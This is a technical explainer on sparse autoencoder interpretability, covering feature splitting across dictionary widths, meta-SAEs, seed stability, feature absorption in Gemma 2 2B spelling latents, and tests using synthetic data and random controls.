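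Testing every combination of latents would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues sort them by decoder similarity. A *novel latent* has no close match in the small SAE, and a *reconstruction latent* has at least one. Bussmann and Leask report the counts for two GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, inserting each of the 1,536 into the smaller SAE on its own:

| Latents from the larger SAE | Lowered the error | Raised the error | Total |
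|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (similarity up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction (similarity above 0.7) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

The threshold correctly predicts the direction of the change for about 80% of the latents overall, 96% of novel latents and 68% of reconstruction latents. Nearly a third of the reconstruction latents, which look like finer versions of old ones, also add something the smaller SAE missed.

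One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in the smaller SAE fires on words like "suggest" and "note", and the similarity is only 0.35. The smaller SAE's average error is 0.59 higher when the "make sure" latent is active than when it is not. For the larger SAE, the difference is 0.29. Inserting all 657 novel latents into the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%.

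Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts, because adding them alongside would count the same content twice. Leask and colleagues linked each one to every latent it resembled in the smaller SAE and swapped each linked group as a whole. These swaps almost always lowered L0. They moved in small steps from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest. The method also worked on two Gemma Scope SAEs, with a best threshold of 0.4. The nurse latent with a similarity of 0.6 would be novel under the GPT-2 threshold but a reconstruction latent under the Gemma one.

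Some latents in the larger SAE closely resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that they combine those smaller-SAE latents. The links between the two SAEs therefore do not always form a tree. For example, a latent for elderly nurses might match both "elderly" and "nurse", and it would be a mistake to count it as another fragment of a split concept of a person.

In the same series of SAEs, a weekday latent in the 768-latent SAE is replaced by latents for single days in the 49,152-latent SAE, according to an author reply in the comments on the stitching post. The weekday latent lies close to the average of the day latents. This bears directly on shared content because averaging tends to cancel what distinguishes the days and keep what they have in common.

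The commenter proposed checking whether the pieces of a split latent fire together. If they often fire on the same tokens, they would span a space together, as red, green and blue span a space of colours. If they almost never do, they would be alternatives, like breeds of dog. The test is easy to run, but firing together is stronger evidence for a shared space than firing apart is for separate alternatives, because training for sparsity discourages latents from firing together even when they describe one continuous feature.

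### Taking latents apart with a meta-SAE

A more systematic way to look for shared content is to train a *meta-SAE*, an SAE that learns to reconstruct the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. Leask and colleagues trained one on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It had 2,304 units, called meta-latents, and used about four on average to reconstruct each direction.

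The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an earlier account of the work, Bart, Michael and Patrick give the strength of each, including 0.31 for science, 0.30 for prominent figures, 0.21 for Germany and 0.19 for the capital E. They argue that this breakdown is unsurprising because Einstein is always a scientist and always famous, so the sparsest way to represent those facts is to build them into the Einstein latent.

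To test whether such breakdowns make sense, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The breakdowns are still incomplete, as the meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some components are also odd. For example, the latent for the Android operating system includes a meta-latent for Californian cities.

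The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from an ordinary small SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. The specific latents of a large SAE can therefore still contain general content that has its own latents in a small one.

Bart and colleagues traced how a latent for the word "talk" split in a larger SAE. In an SAE with 24,576 latents, it had a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the SAE with 49,152, it split into seven latents, such as "talk" as a noun and "talk" at the start of a sentence. They list the meta-latents for six of the seven, and all six include the one for talking. We would expect this pattern if the model had a general concept that the wider SAE had divided. But they trained this meta-SAE on eight SAEs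 of different widths, so broad latents appeared repeatedly in its training data. They suspect this is largely why talking has its own meta-latent.

They also tested whether the components affect what the model predicts. Replacing GPT-2's Tokyo latent with its Paris latent changed all four facts they checked, putting Tokyo in France and Europe, with French as its language and the euro as its currency. Editing only some of the meta-latents made French and the euro the likeliest answers while leaving Tokyo in Japan and Asia, though Japan was only slightly likelier than France. Other edits made less sense. One moved Tokyo to France by removing three of its meta-latents and adding one for words that end in "-us".

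These results weaken the assumption that latents are basic units, but they don't establish that meta-latents are. One commenter pointed out that even an ideal dictionary might yield a smaller, lossy meta-SAE that discards rare properties with little penalty. Bart and colleagues don't claim to have found the true atoms of the model's computation. For a concept like "person", a meta-latent shared by many narrow latents is a good candidate to test by ablation.

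### Retraining with a different seed

A new random seed can also change which latents an SAE learns. Researchers need to know the size of this effect to tell whether a split comes from greater width or from the seed. Published estimates look contradictory. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose report that two SAEs on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, shared only about 30% of their latents. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size and found a close match for 94% of latents.

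The two comparisons differ in almost every respect:

| | Leask and colleagues | Paulo and Belrose |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with a match | 94% | 30% |
| Language model | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3 8B |
| Width | 768 to 98,304 across the series | About 131,000 |
| Source of sparsity | A penalty on activity | Only the $K$ most active latents kept (TopK) |
| Activations | The main stream between layers | A feedforward network within a layer |
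| Test for a match | Decoder similarity above 0.7 | The same one-to-one partner by encoder and by decoder, with both similarities at least 0.7 |

One-to-one pairing explains little of the gap, because Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share when they let each latent match its nearest neighbour instead. SAE width explains more of it, since on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, they found 42% overlap between SAEs with about 32,000 latents, and the overlap fell as they added latents.

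The way an SAE is made sparse also affects how consistently its latents reappear across training runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of SAE on GPT-2 at a single width of 16,384. It called a latent stable if a close match appeared in at least 95% of the other training runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. With a penalty on activity, 81% of latents were stable and 0.3% unstable. With TopK and a similar number of active latents, 52% were stable and 9.8% unstable. The more stable SAEs explained less of the variance in the activations (83% against 89%), so stability alone is not a reason to prefer them.

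Short training makes the problem worse, and the usual quality scores can fail to show it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one kind of SAE, training on 5 million tokens gave reconstruction only modestly worse than the reference, but just 2% of its latents passed the strict test for a match, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens. More training helps only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

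Latents that fail to recur tend to be less important. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, removing unstable latents damaged reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, though the unstable latents as a group spanned similar subspaces in each run. The unstable latents' labels also more often concerned surface details such as fragments of words. A latent for people that appears in nearly every run is therefore better evidence about the model than one that appears in only one.

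A clear label is a poor substitute for this check. Paulo and Belrose found a latent for abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations whose description predicted its activity well, but its closest match in another run had an unrelated meaning. Gerasimov and colleagues obtained high interpretation scores for latents in SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, but few of those latents recurred across seeds.

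### What a change of width reveals about the model

Comparing SAEs that differ only in their random seed shows how many latents change even when width stays the same. In the GPT-2 SAEs, about 6% of latents lacked a close match at the same width, while 43% lacked one when the width doubled from 768 to 1,536, so greater width probably caused most of that change. Comparing one narrow and one wide SAE on Llama 3 8B would not support the same conclusion, because most latents there change with the seed alone. To attribute the loss of a broad latent to width, a researcher would have to train several SAEs at each width and check that the latent is usually present in the narrow ones and usually absent from the wide ones.

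A split that passes this check shows that the activations differ between the narrower cases, as the base64 latents do for encoded text and other base64 strings. It does not show that the language model lacks a general concept, since the model is the same at every dictionary width.

A broad latent in a narrow SAE also doesn't prove that the general concept exists. An SAE with too few latents may use one direction to approximate several unrelated things. Suppose a model represents relatives and customers by two directions at right angles. A latent halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, so both would count as its descendants at the usual threshold.

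Comparing the narrow latents with each other is more informative. If each is an equal mix of a shared person direction and its own specific direction, and all these directions are at right angles, the latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5, compared with 0 if they have nothing in common. Bart and colleagues note that latents split from the same parent are significantly similar to each other, which favours shared content in the cases they studied. Ablation and steering are needed to test whether the model uses that content.

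Comparing only two dictionary widths could suggest that a concept fragments or that it becomes clearer, depending on which two are used. Leask and colleagues tested how well the best single latent at each width identified a concept, using eight datasets on subjects such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. Accuracy did not rise or fall consistently with width, and the pattern differed between datasets.

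## Finding the cases a general latent misses

Comparing SAEs of different widths can show that narrower latents have replaced a broad one. It is worse at revealing feature absorption, in which the broad latent stays in the dictionary but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. A two-latent example shows why training favours absorption.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues prove the effect for a general feature and a specific feature that appears only alongside it. As an illustration, let the general feature be "person", with direction $g$, and the specific one "Marie Curie", with direction $s$. Every mention of Marie Curie is a mention of a person. So the activation $x$ is $g + s$ when the text mentions her, $g$ when it mentions somebody else, and 0 when it mentions nobody. Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and the SAE has two latents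 and no biases:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((g - \delta s)\cdot x\big), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s \cdot x)$$

$$d_1 = g, \qquad d_2 = s + \delta g$$

The number $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). As it increases, the person latent becomes less active when Marie Curie appears, and the Marie Curie latent adds more of the person direction.

When the text mentions somebody else, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the reconstruction is $g$, as it should be. When it mentions Marie Curie, $z_1 = 1 - \delta$ and $z_2 = 1$, and the reconstruction is

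$$(1-\delta)\,g + (s + \delta g) = g + s$$

This is exactly right for every value of $\delta$, so reconstruction error gives training no reason to avoid absorption. The penalty on activity gives it a reason to absorb. If $p_{11}$ is the share of activations with both features and $p_{10}$ the share with "person" alone, the expected penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$) is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

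If $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, the penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Real text mentions Marie Curie less often than this, but a lower frequency makes the reduction smaller without reversing it.

The penalty used for Claude 3 Sonnet also counts the length of each decoder direction, and at full absorption $d_2 = s + g$ has length $\sqrt{2}$. With lengths counted, or with every direction fixed at length 1, the penalty becomes

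$$p_{11}\left(1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + p_{10}$$

| $\delta$ | Activity of the person latent on "Marie Curie" | Penalty, lengths ignored | Penalty, lengths counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.271 |

Absorption still lowers the penalty, but by 0.029 instead of 0.05. The penalty increases with distance, and the straight line from 0 to $g + s$ is shorter than the path along $g$ and then along $s$.

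Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares only the solutions along one path, from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$, and doesn't show that the best possible SAE absorbs. The proof also assumes orthogonal features with fixed strengths and an SAE without biases. Whether training reaches full absorption is a question for experiments.

### A toy model with known features

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations whose features they had chosen. Their toy model has four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. The first appears in 25% of activations and each of the others in 5%. When the features appeared independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all four.

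The researchers then allowed the second feature to appear only together with the first, still in 5% of activations. This gives the same frequencies as in the example above, and training produced full absorption. The general latent fired when the general feature appeared alone, but not when the specific feature was also present. The specific latent's decoder direction became a mixture of the two features. The two independent features were unaffected.

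The general latent in this SAE has perfect precision and 80% recall. The general feature is present at full strength in the 20% of cases the latent misses, because the researchers put it there.

Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature's strength varied slightly, the general latent still fired alongside the specific one, but at 0.22 instead of 1.00, and it stopped firing once the feature's strength dropped to 0.75. The specific latent adds a fixed mixture of the two directions, so the general latent only has to make small corrections. In another variant, the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent's activity fell only to 0.67 when both were present. This variant is closer to real names, since "Washington" is sometimes a president and sometimes a city.

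Absorption can still occur without a penalty on activity. Chanin and colleagues found it in a toy SAE that keeps only the most active latents, about two per activation. Merging two features into one latent frees a place for another latent, which improves the reconstruction.

### The word "short"

The best-documented case in a real language model concerns spelling. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 fires on most words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a probe correctly classifies it as starting with S. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on variants such as "SHORT".

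The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on this word latent 1085 is about five times as active as latent 6510 usually is, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction as latent 6510 usually does. Matching latents by direction would miss it, because 0.12 is far below the thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 that researchers use to match latents across SAEs. A latent for one named person could likewise have a low cosine similarity with a probe's direction for "person" and still supply all of the person content when it fires.

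Two ablations show that the model depends on this contribution. Chanin and colleagues prompted the model to name the first letter of "short" and measured its score for S minus its average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When they subtracted the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared, so it had come from the latent's S content rather than anything else it encodes about "short".

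Absorption may also make it harder to control a model through its general latents. In a related experiment, Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for a randomly chosen letter. In the best SAEs this edit often changed the model's answer, but it worked completely on some words and had no effect on others, which the averages don't show. Absorption would produce this pattern, although the experiment did not test whether it was the cause. If a developer suppressed a general latent for harm, the suppression could similarly fail on cases absorbed by other latents.

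### Measuring how often absorption happens

To find out whether "short" was a curiosity, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate. For each letter, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a probe for the letter, and use k-sparse probes to find the letter's main latents. There may be several if the letter has split, as L does into uppercase and lowercase.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
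3. For each of these words, estimate how much removing each active latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

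Suppose the probe correctly classifies 95 of 100 S words, the main latent does not activate on 20 of those 95, and 12 of the 20 pass both tests in step 4. The absorption rate is then 12/95, or about 13%.

Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting examples, and report that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well as 1.0. The cosine threshold is quick to apply but is weak evidence on its own, because Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers per token, and in a space that large roughly one random direction in nine would pass. The procedure therefore relies mostly on the ablation. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has estimated how often the procedure counts a word as absorbed when it isn't.

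Average absorption rates reached about 0.35 in the Gemma Scope SAEs. They rose with width and sparsity, and varied widely between letters. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including SAEs that keep only the most active latents. All of the hundreds of SAEs they tested showed some absorption.

It makes sense that absorption rises with width, because a specific latent has to exist before it can absorb anything, and a wider SAE has latents for rarer things. A narrow SAE with no latent for Marie Curie has to represent her partly with its person latent, while a wider one with a latent for her can leave the person latent inactive. As the dictionary grows, the general latent may stop activating for one individual after another, which looks like a concept breaking up.

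### Limits of the absorption rate

The rate is probably an underestimate. A case counts only if the main latents don't activate at all, which excludes partial absorption, and only if one latent clearly contributes more than the others, which excludes absorption spread across two or three latents.

The ablation test also stops working from about layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has copied the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, so removing a latent at the word has no effect on the answer, whatever that latent contains. A rate of zero in those layers would not be evidence for or against absorption there.

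*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, uses a later version without ablation. It measures how much of the probe's direction each latent adds, and calculates the share that comes from absorbing latents:

$$\text{score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

Here $A$ is the total amount of the probe's direction that the absorbing latents add, and $M$ is the amount that the main latents add. If the main latent supplies 0.2 of the direction and two other latents supply 0.5 and 0.3, the score for that word is 0.8, but the original procedure would not count the word at all. This approach can be used in late layers because it doesn't rely on ablation. However, a high score no longer shows that the model uses the direction.

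Both versions need a trustworthy probe, and first letters are an unusually easy case. Nobody disputes that "short" starts with S, the labels need no manual annotation, and the model can give its answer in one token. *SAEBench* still uses the first-letter task. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* goes beyond spelling and measures absorption for families of concepts in GPT-2, but membership in such a family is also much easier to settle than whether something is harmful.

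For harm, the labels may be wrong or contested. If the labellers mark every use of "kill" as harmful, a harm latent that correctly does not activate on "kill the process" in a programming manual will seem to have missed a case. If they overlook subtle harms, such as a carer withholding someone's medicine, the test will not include those cases. Step 2 also discards every case that the probe gets wrong. The absorption rate for harm would then be most informative about obvious harms, where a gap in the concept is most likely to be noticed anyway.

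### Another effect called absorption

Published papers use "absorption" both for a general latent that fails to fire and for something close to the reverse. In *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), it means that a parent concept and its children, such as fruit and apple, banana and pear, collapse into one shared family direction, leaving only the general direction.

Their argument also compares costs. Suppose each child that is present adds the family direction $v$ plus a direction of its own with strength $\alpha$, and the SAE pays a fixed price $\lambda$ for each active latent. With $k$ children present, a separate latent for each gives a perfect reconstruction and costs $\lambda k$. A single family latent costs $\lambda$ but loses the children's own directions, an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The family latent is cheaper when

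$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

If $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, merging lowers the loss only when the penalty per latent exceeds 0.5 with two children present, or 0.33 with four. With only one child present, merging never lowers the loss.

The prediction held in simulations, but the evidence from a real model, Pythia 160M, is more mixed. The researchers' preregistered measure correlated with the theory's threshold in the wrong direction (+0.41), which they traced to differences in family size. They then developed a new measure, based on how closely the SAE's decoder directions match a family's shared direction compared with its members' directions. On held-out families, its correlations were in the predicted direction in two layers (−0.61 and −0.91). Steering with a family's direction raised the model's score for the category, but steering with a member's direction raised it by the same amount,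 so the effect isn't specific to the general direction.

If this happened with concepts of people, an SAE would have a latent for "person" but none for "Marie Curie". With the absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe, the SAE would have a "Marie Curie" latent, and the "person" latent would fail to activate on her name. Evidence for one of these failures is not evidence for the other, and only absorption bears on why a general latent fails to activate.

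### What a silent latent can mean

A latent can miss a case for reasons other than absorption. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) re-examined the first-letter task with 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Of the words missed by the latent that best covered each letter, only 19% were cases of absorption.

Some of the other misses come from the model itself. The latent for B, for example, tends to miss Indonesian verbs that start with "ber-". It missed 84 such verbs that a probe classified correctly, and other latents had absorbed only one of them. The researchers attribute these misses to the model's weak encoding of the first letter. Other misses come from very sparse SAEs that have no proper latent for the letter. The labels may also be slightly wrong. Many of these latents respond to a letter near the start of a word,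 so the latent for B also fires on "getBean".

The total number of misses therefore doesn't predict absorption well. Across the 36 SAEs, the share of a letter's words that its main latent missed correlated with the absorption rate at only 0.15. The correlation rose to 0.95 when the researchers counted only misses on which another latent associated with the letter was active. This count requires labels but no probe, so it could be useful for concepts that have good labels but poor probes.

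The study also suggests that an absorbing latent isn't always a special case of the main latent. In one SAE the main latent for S missed 682 words, and a single other latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a word, including in "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S. Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. Their stronger evidence is that about half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fire don't start with the letter. They also found that in 99.99% of cases, neither the set of tokens on which the absorbing latent fires nor the set for the main latent contained the other. This evidence is weak, because under full absorption the two latents never fire together, so the result would be the same even if one concept were strictly a special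 case of the other.

The "person" content that a general latent misses might not be in a latent for a kind of person. A latent for hospitals could carry it when the text describes a patient, and a search limited to latents labelled with names and professions would not find it. The content may also be spread across many latents. In one SAE with about 65,000 latents, a letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed words.

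An SAE that keeps only the $K$ most active latents scores every latent before selecting, so its scores can show why a general latent didn't fire. Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked at words on which a more specific latent fired and the general one didn't. With $K = 20$, the general latent's score was positive on 85–96% of these words, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. Where the general latent's score was positive, the activation matched its template, but it didn't fire because other latents scored higher. With $K$ at 80 or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so it wasn't always close to being selected.

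So a researcher who finds that a "person" latent is silent on some passage has several explanations to choose between, and needs results from outside the latent to do so:

| Result on a case where the general latent is silent | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A probe finds the concept, and removing its direction from one other latent changes the model's answer | Absorption by that latent |
| A probe finds the concept, and several latents each add a little of its direction | Absorption spread over many latents, which the original rate would miss |
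| A probe finds the concept, but no active latent adds its direction | The SAE's reconstruction has left the concept out |
| Probes find the concept only weakly, and the model answers badly | The model itself represents this case poorly |

Only the last row is evidence against the model having the general concept in that case, and even there a better probe might change the conclusion. The first row is evidence for a shared concept. Chanin and colleagues ran their ablations on words that the probe had not seen in training, so the direction that mattered for an absorbed word was one the probe had learned from other words. The same result for people would require a probe trained on, say, nurses and customers to find a direction that also affects the model's answers about a refugee for whom the "person" latent never fires.

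## Testing whether the training objective created the fragments

Chanin and colleagues knew that SAE training had hidden a general feature in their toy model because they had built that feature into the model. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers have to test less directly whether SAE training broke up a general "person" latent. They can train SAEs on artificial data with known features, compare ordinary SAEs with partly random ones, or change the training objective and see whether the general latent comes back.

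### Artificial data with known features

The simplest example of needless splitting is the pair of round clusters that Makelov and colleagues used. They drew points from these two clouds in 100 dimensions:

$$x = \pm\mu + \varepsilon$$

The clouds are centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, each at distance 2 from the origin, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance 1 in every dimension. One can tell which cloud a point came from more than 95% of the time, so the natural dictionary has two latents, one pointing at each centre. An SAE with only two latents learns this dictionary if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is between about 1 and 3.

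Makelov and colleagues compared this pair with a larger, untrained SAE that had 1,000 latents. They drew the latents' directions at random from the two clouds and tuned only the scale of the encoder. The larger SAE matched or beat the best possible pair on the training loss at every $\lambda$ for which the pair still fires on more than a handful of points. When they trained SAEs with many latents on the same points, those SAEs also used many of their latents.

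The average squared length of a point is 104, but only 5 of that lies along the line through the two centres. The other 99 is noise, which two latents on that line cannot reconstruct. A thousand random latents can each reconstruct a little of the noise, which lowers the loss even though none of them represents anything.

Fragments like these would not resemble each other. Two latents drawn from the same cloud have an average cosine similarity of about 0.04, with a typical spread of 0.1, so a researcher would probably judge them unrelated. Similarity between fragments is evidence of shared content, but its absence doesn't rule shared content out. The example differs greatly from a language model, where much of what looks like noise around one concept consists of other features.

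A strong feature can also keep a weaker one out of the dictionary. Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 sentences in which one person gives something to another, and studied a part of the model that represents both names. Their SAEs often learned a latent for every recipient's name, but never more than 22 for givers' names, even with 8,192 latents and a wide range of settings. The directions for recipients' names were only somewhat longer than those for givers' names, but when the researchers shrank them, latents for givers appeared and those for recipients disappeared. GPT-2 uses the giver's name in this part of the model, mainly to make itself less likely to repeat that name as the answer, so the SAEs lacked latents for something the model was using.

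Korznikov and colleagues tested recovery with far more features, placing 3,200 in 100 dimensions with about 20 present at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, a closer match to the data than anyone could achieve with a real model. When all features were equally common, an SAE that kept exactly 20 latents on every activation recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs, which limit activity less strictly, recovered almost none. In one of these, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The first SAE's success shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features, so missing information can't explain the other designs' failures.

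The same SAE recovered only 43% of the features when some were much rarer than others, as in real text. Nearly all the features that any of the SAEs recovered were among the most common, which fits the link between frequency and latents in Claude 3 Sonnet.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a closer imitation of a language model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at a time. Some features tend to appear together, and 10,880 features form 128 trees in which a child appears only with its parent and siblings never appear together. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. The best SAE's latents detected their features with an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for probes trained on the same activations. Every feature is a direction by construction, so the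 researchers attribute the gap to the SAEs rather than to a failure of the linear representation hypothesis.

Good reconstruction did not reliably indicate good latents here. One design picks its latents one at a time, choosing whichever best fits the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. It reconstructed the activations best, but its latents matched the true features poorly. When the researchers put the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved while its latents got worse.

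The proof shows that absorption lowers the loss, but training may not find a solution with absorption. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 ordinary SAEs on artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. In most settings, some features in the data appeared only together with a parent. No SAE recovered the whole dictionary, and none had a latent that cleanly merged two features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but most latents lay far from any true feature, and the codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common method across many more settings, also showed no full recovery or merging.

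Plascencia found splits in 5 of the 20 SAEs with 512 latents, and none in SAEs with 256. In each split, two or more latents had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the same true feature. The splits are certainly artifacts of the dictionary, since every true feature is a single direction, but the latents in them are near-duplicates rather than narrower kinds of one thing. All these SAEs used the original penalty on activity, so newer designs may behave differently.

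| Artificial data | True features | Latents | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, equally common features | 3,200 | 3,200 | 99.9% for one design, almost none for three |
| Korznikov and colleagues, common and rare features | 3,200 | 3,200 | 43% for one design, 7–9% for three |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 4,096 | Best average F1 about 0.88, against 0.97 for probes |
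| Plascencia | 256 | 256 or 512 | At most 3.6% of features on average in any setting |

Each study measures recovery differently, so the rows are not directly comparable. Still, SAEs often failed to find features known to be present, even in conditions more favorable to them than those in a real language model. The absence of a "person" latent is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

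### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

A researcher who finds a dozen clear latents for kinds of people should ask how many would turn up by chance. The controls that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B help answer this, but they differ greatly in how random they are. The table gives results for one SAE design at an L0 of 160.

| SAE | What stays random | Variance explained | Concept detection with one latent | Causal editing |
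|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each decoder direction keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Decoder directions never change | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | The templates that control when latents fire never change | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best-known result, an interpretability score of 0.87 against 0.90, comes from the soft-frozen version. To compute this score, one language model describes a latent from the examples that activate it most strongly, and another uses the description to guess which of 100 passages activate it. The score depends only on when the latent activates, which the soft-frozen version can still learn.

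The soft-frozen SAE's decoder directions also have more freedom than "frozen" suggests. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a random start is usually nearly orthogonal to a given feature. A direction can therefore keep a similarity of 0.8 with its start and still reach about 0.6 with the feature, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start will almost never have a similarity of 0.8 or more with a given feature. This rules out an exact match, but the SAE could still have learned directions that partly match many real features.

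The frozen encoder is a better control for claims about labels, because training cannot change its templates. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, where guessing would score 0.5. The partly random dictionaries included a latent labeled as representing kindness and other good traits in people. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, almost any concept will have some that fit it moderately well.

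Training does make a difference. Across three layers in two language models, ordinary SAEs did significantly better than the controls in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and 20 of 30 on causal editing. But these scores don't measure splitting or absorption, so anyone using fragments as evidence should count them in the controls too. If "person" breaks into as many pieces in an SAE with a frozen encoder as in an ordinary one, the number of pieces is not evidence about how the model represents people.

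*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a perfect SAE as a control, alongside SAEs with random weights or shuffled directions. The perfect SAE runs on artificial data, and its latents have exactly the directions and activations of the true features. If a trained SAE scores higher than the perfect one on a benchmark, that benchmark is measuring something other than recovery of the true features.

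### Too few latents, or too few at a time

Wide SAEs tend to absorb general features, but a narrow SAE can err in the other direction by merging features that often appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this *hedging*. Suppose a model represents "person" and "distress" by two directions at right angles, both of length 1, and an SAE has room for only one latent. Let $a$ be the share of activations with only a person, $b$ the share with only distress (in an animal, say), and $c$ the share with both, where $a$ is larger than $b$. Leaving out biases and the penalty on activity, the best direction for the latent makes an angle $\theta$ with "person", towards "distress", where

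$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2c}{a-b}$$

If the two never appear together, $c$ is zero and the latent points along "person". If $a = 0.15$ and $b = c = 0.05$, the latent points 22.5 degrees away from "person", with components of 0.92 along "person" and 0.38 along "distress". This mixed direction lowers the average error from 0.10 to about 0.08. An SAE with two latents can separate the features. Someone comparing the two SAEs might report that a concept of a distressed person had split, although the model already had two separate features.

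An L0 that is too low also encourages mixing. When an average activation contains 34 features, an SAE limited to 15 latents has to leave some features out or put several into one latent. As L0 rose, precision fell and recall rose in the SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, as in the first-letter SAEs. Plascencia instead varied the penalty weight in SAEs with 256 latents. As the weight rose from 0.0001 to 0.003, the average number of true features with a latent at a similarity of 0.90 or more rose from 2 to 23. It fell to zero at a weight of 0.01. Neither study's best setting carries over to a real language model, because nobody knows how many features a typical activation contains. Researchers can still check whether a split persists across a range of settings.

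A wider SAE with a suitable L0 may restore a general latent that a medium-sized one has lost. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of basic features, with only a few active at a time. They prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE too small to hold all of these features learns the most common ones, and that a larger SAE keeps these and adds rarer ones. A merged latent for "tree beside a pavement" uses one latent instead of two if trees and pavements usually appear together, but it describes a tree in a field poorly. Once the SAE has more latents, separate ones for "tree" and "pavement" describe more scenes efficiently. The theory predicts that a large enough SAE will have latents for both general (parent) features and specific (child) features.

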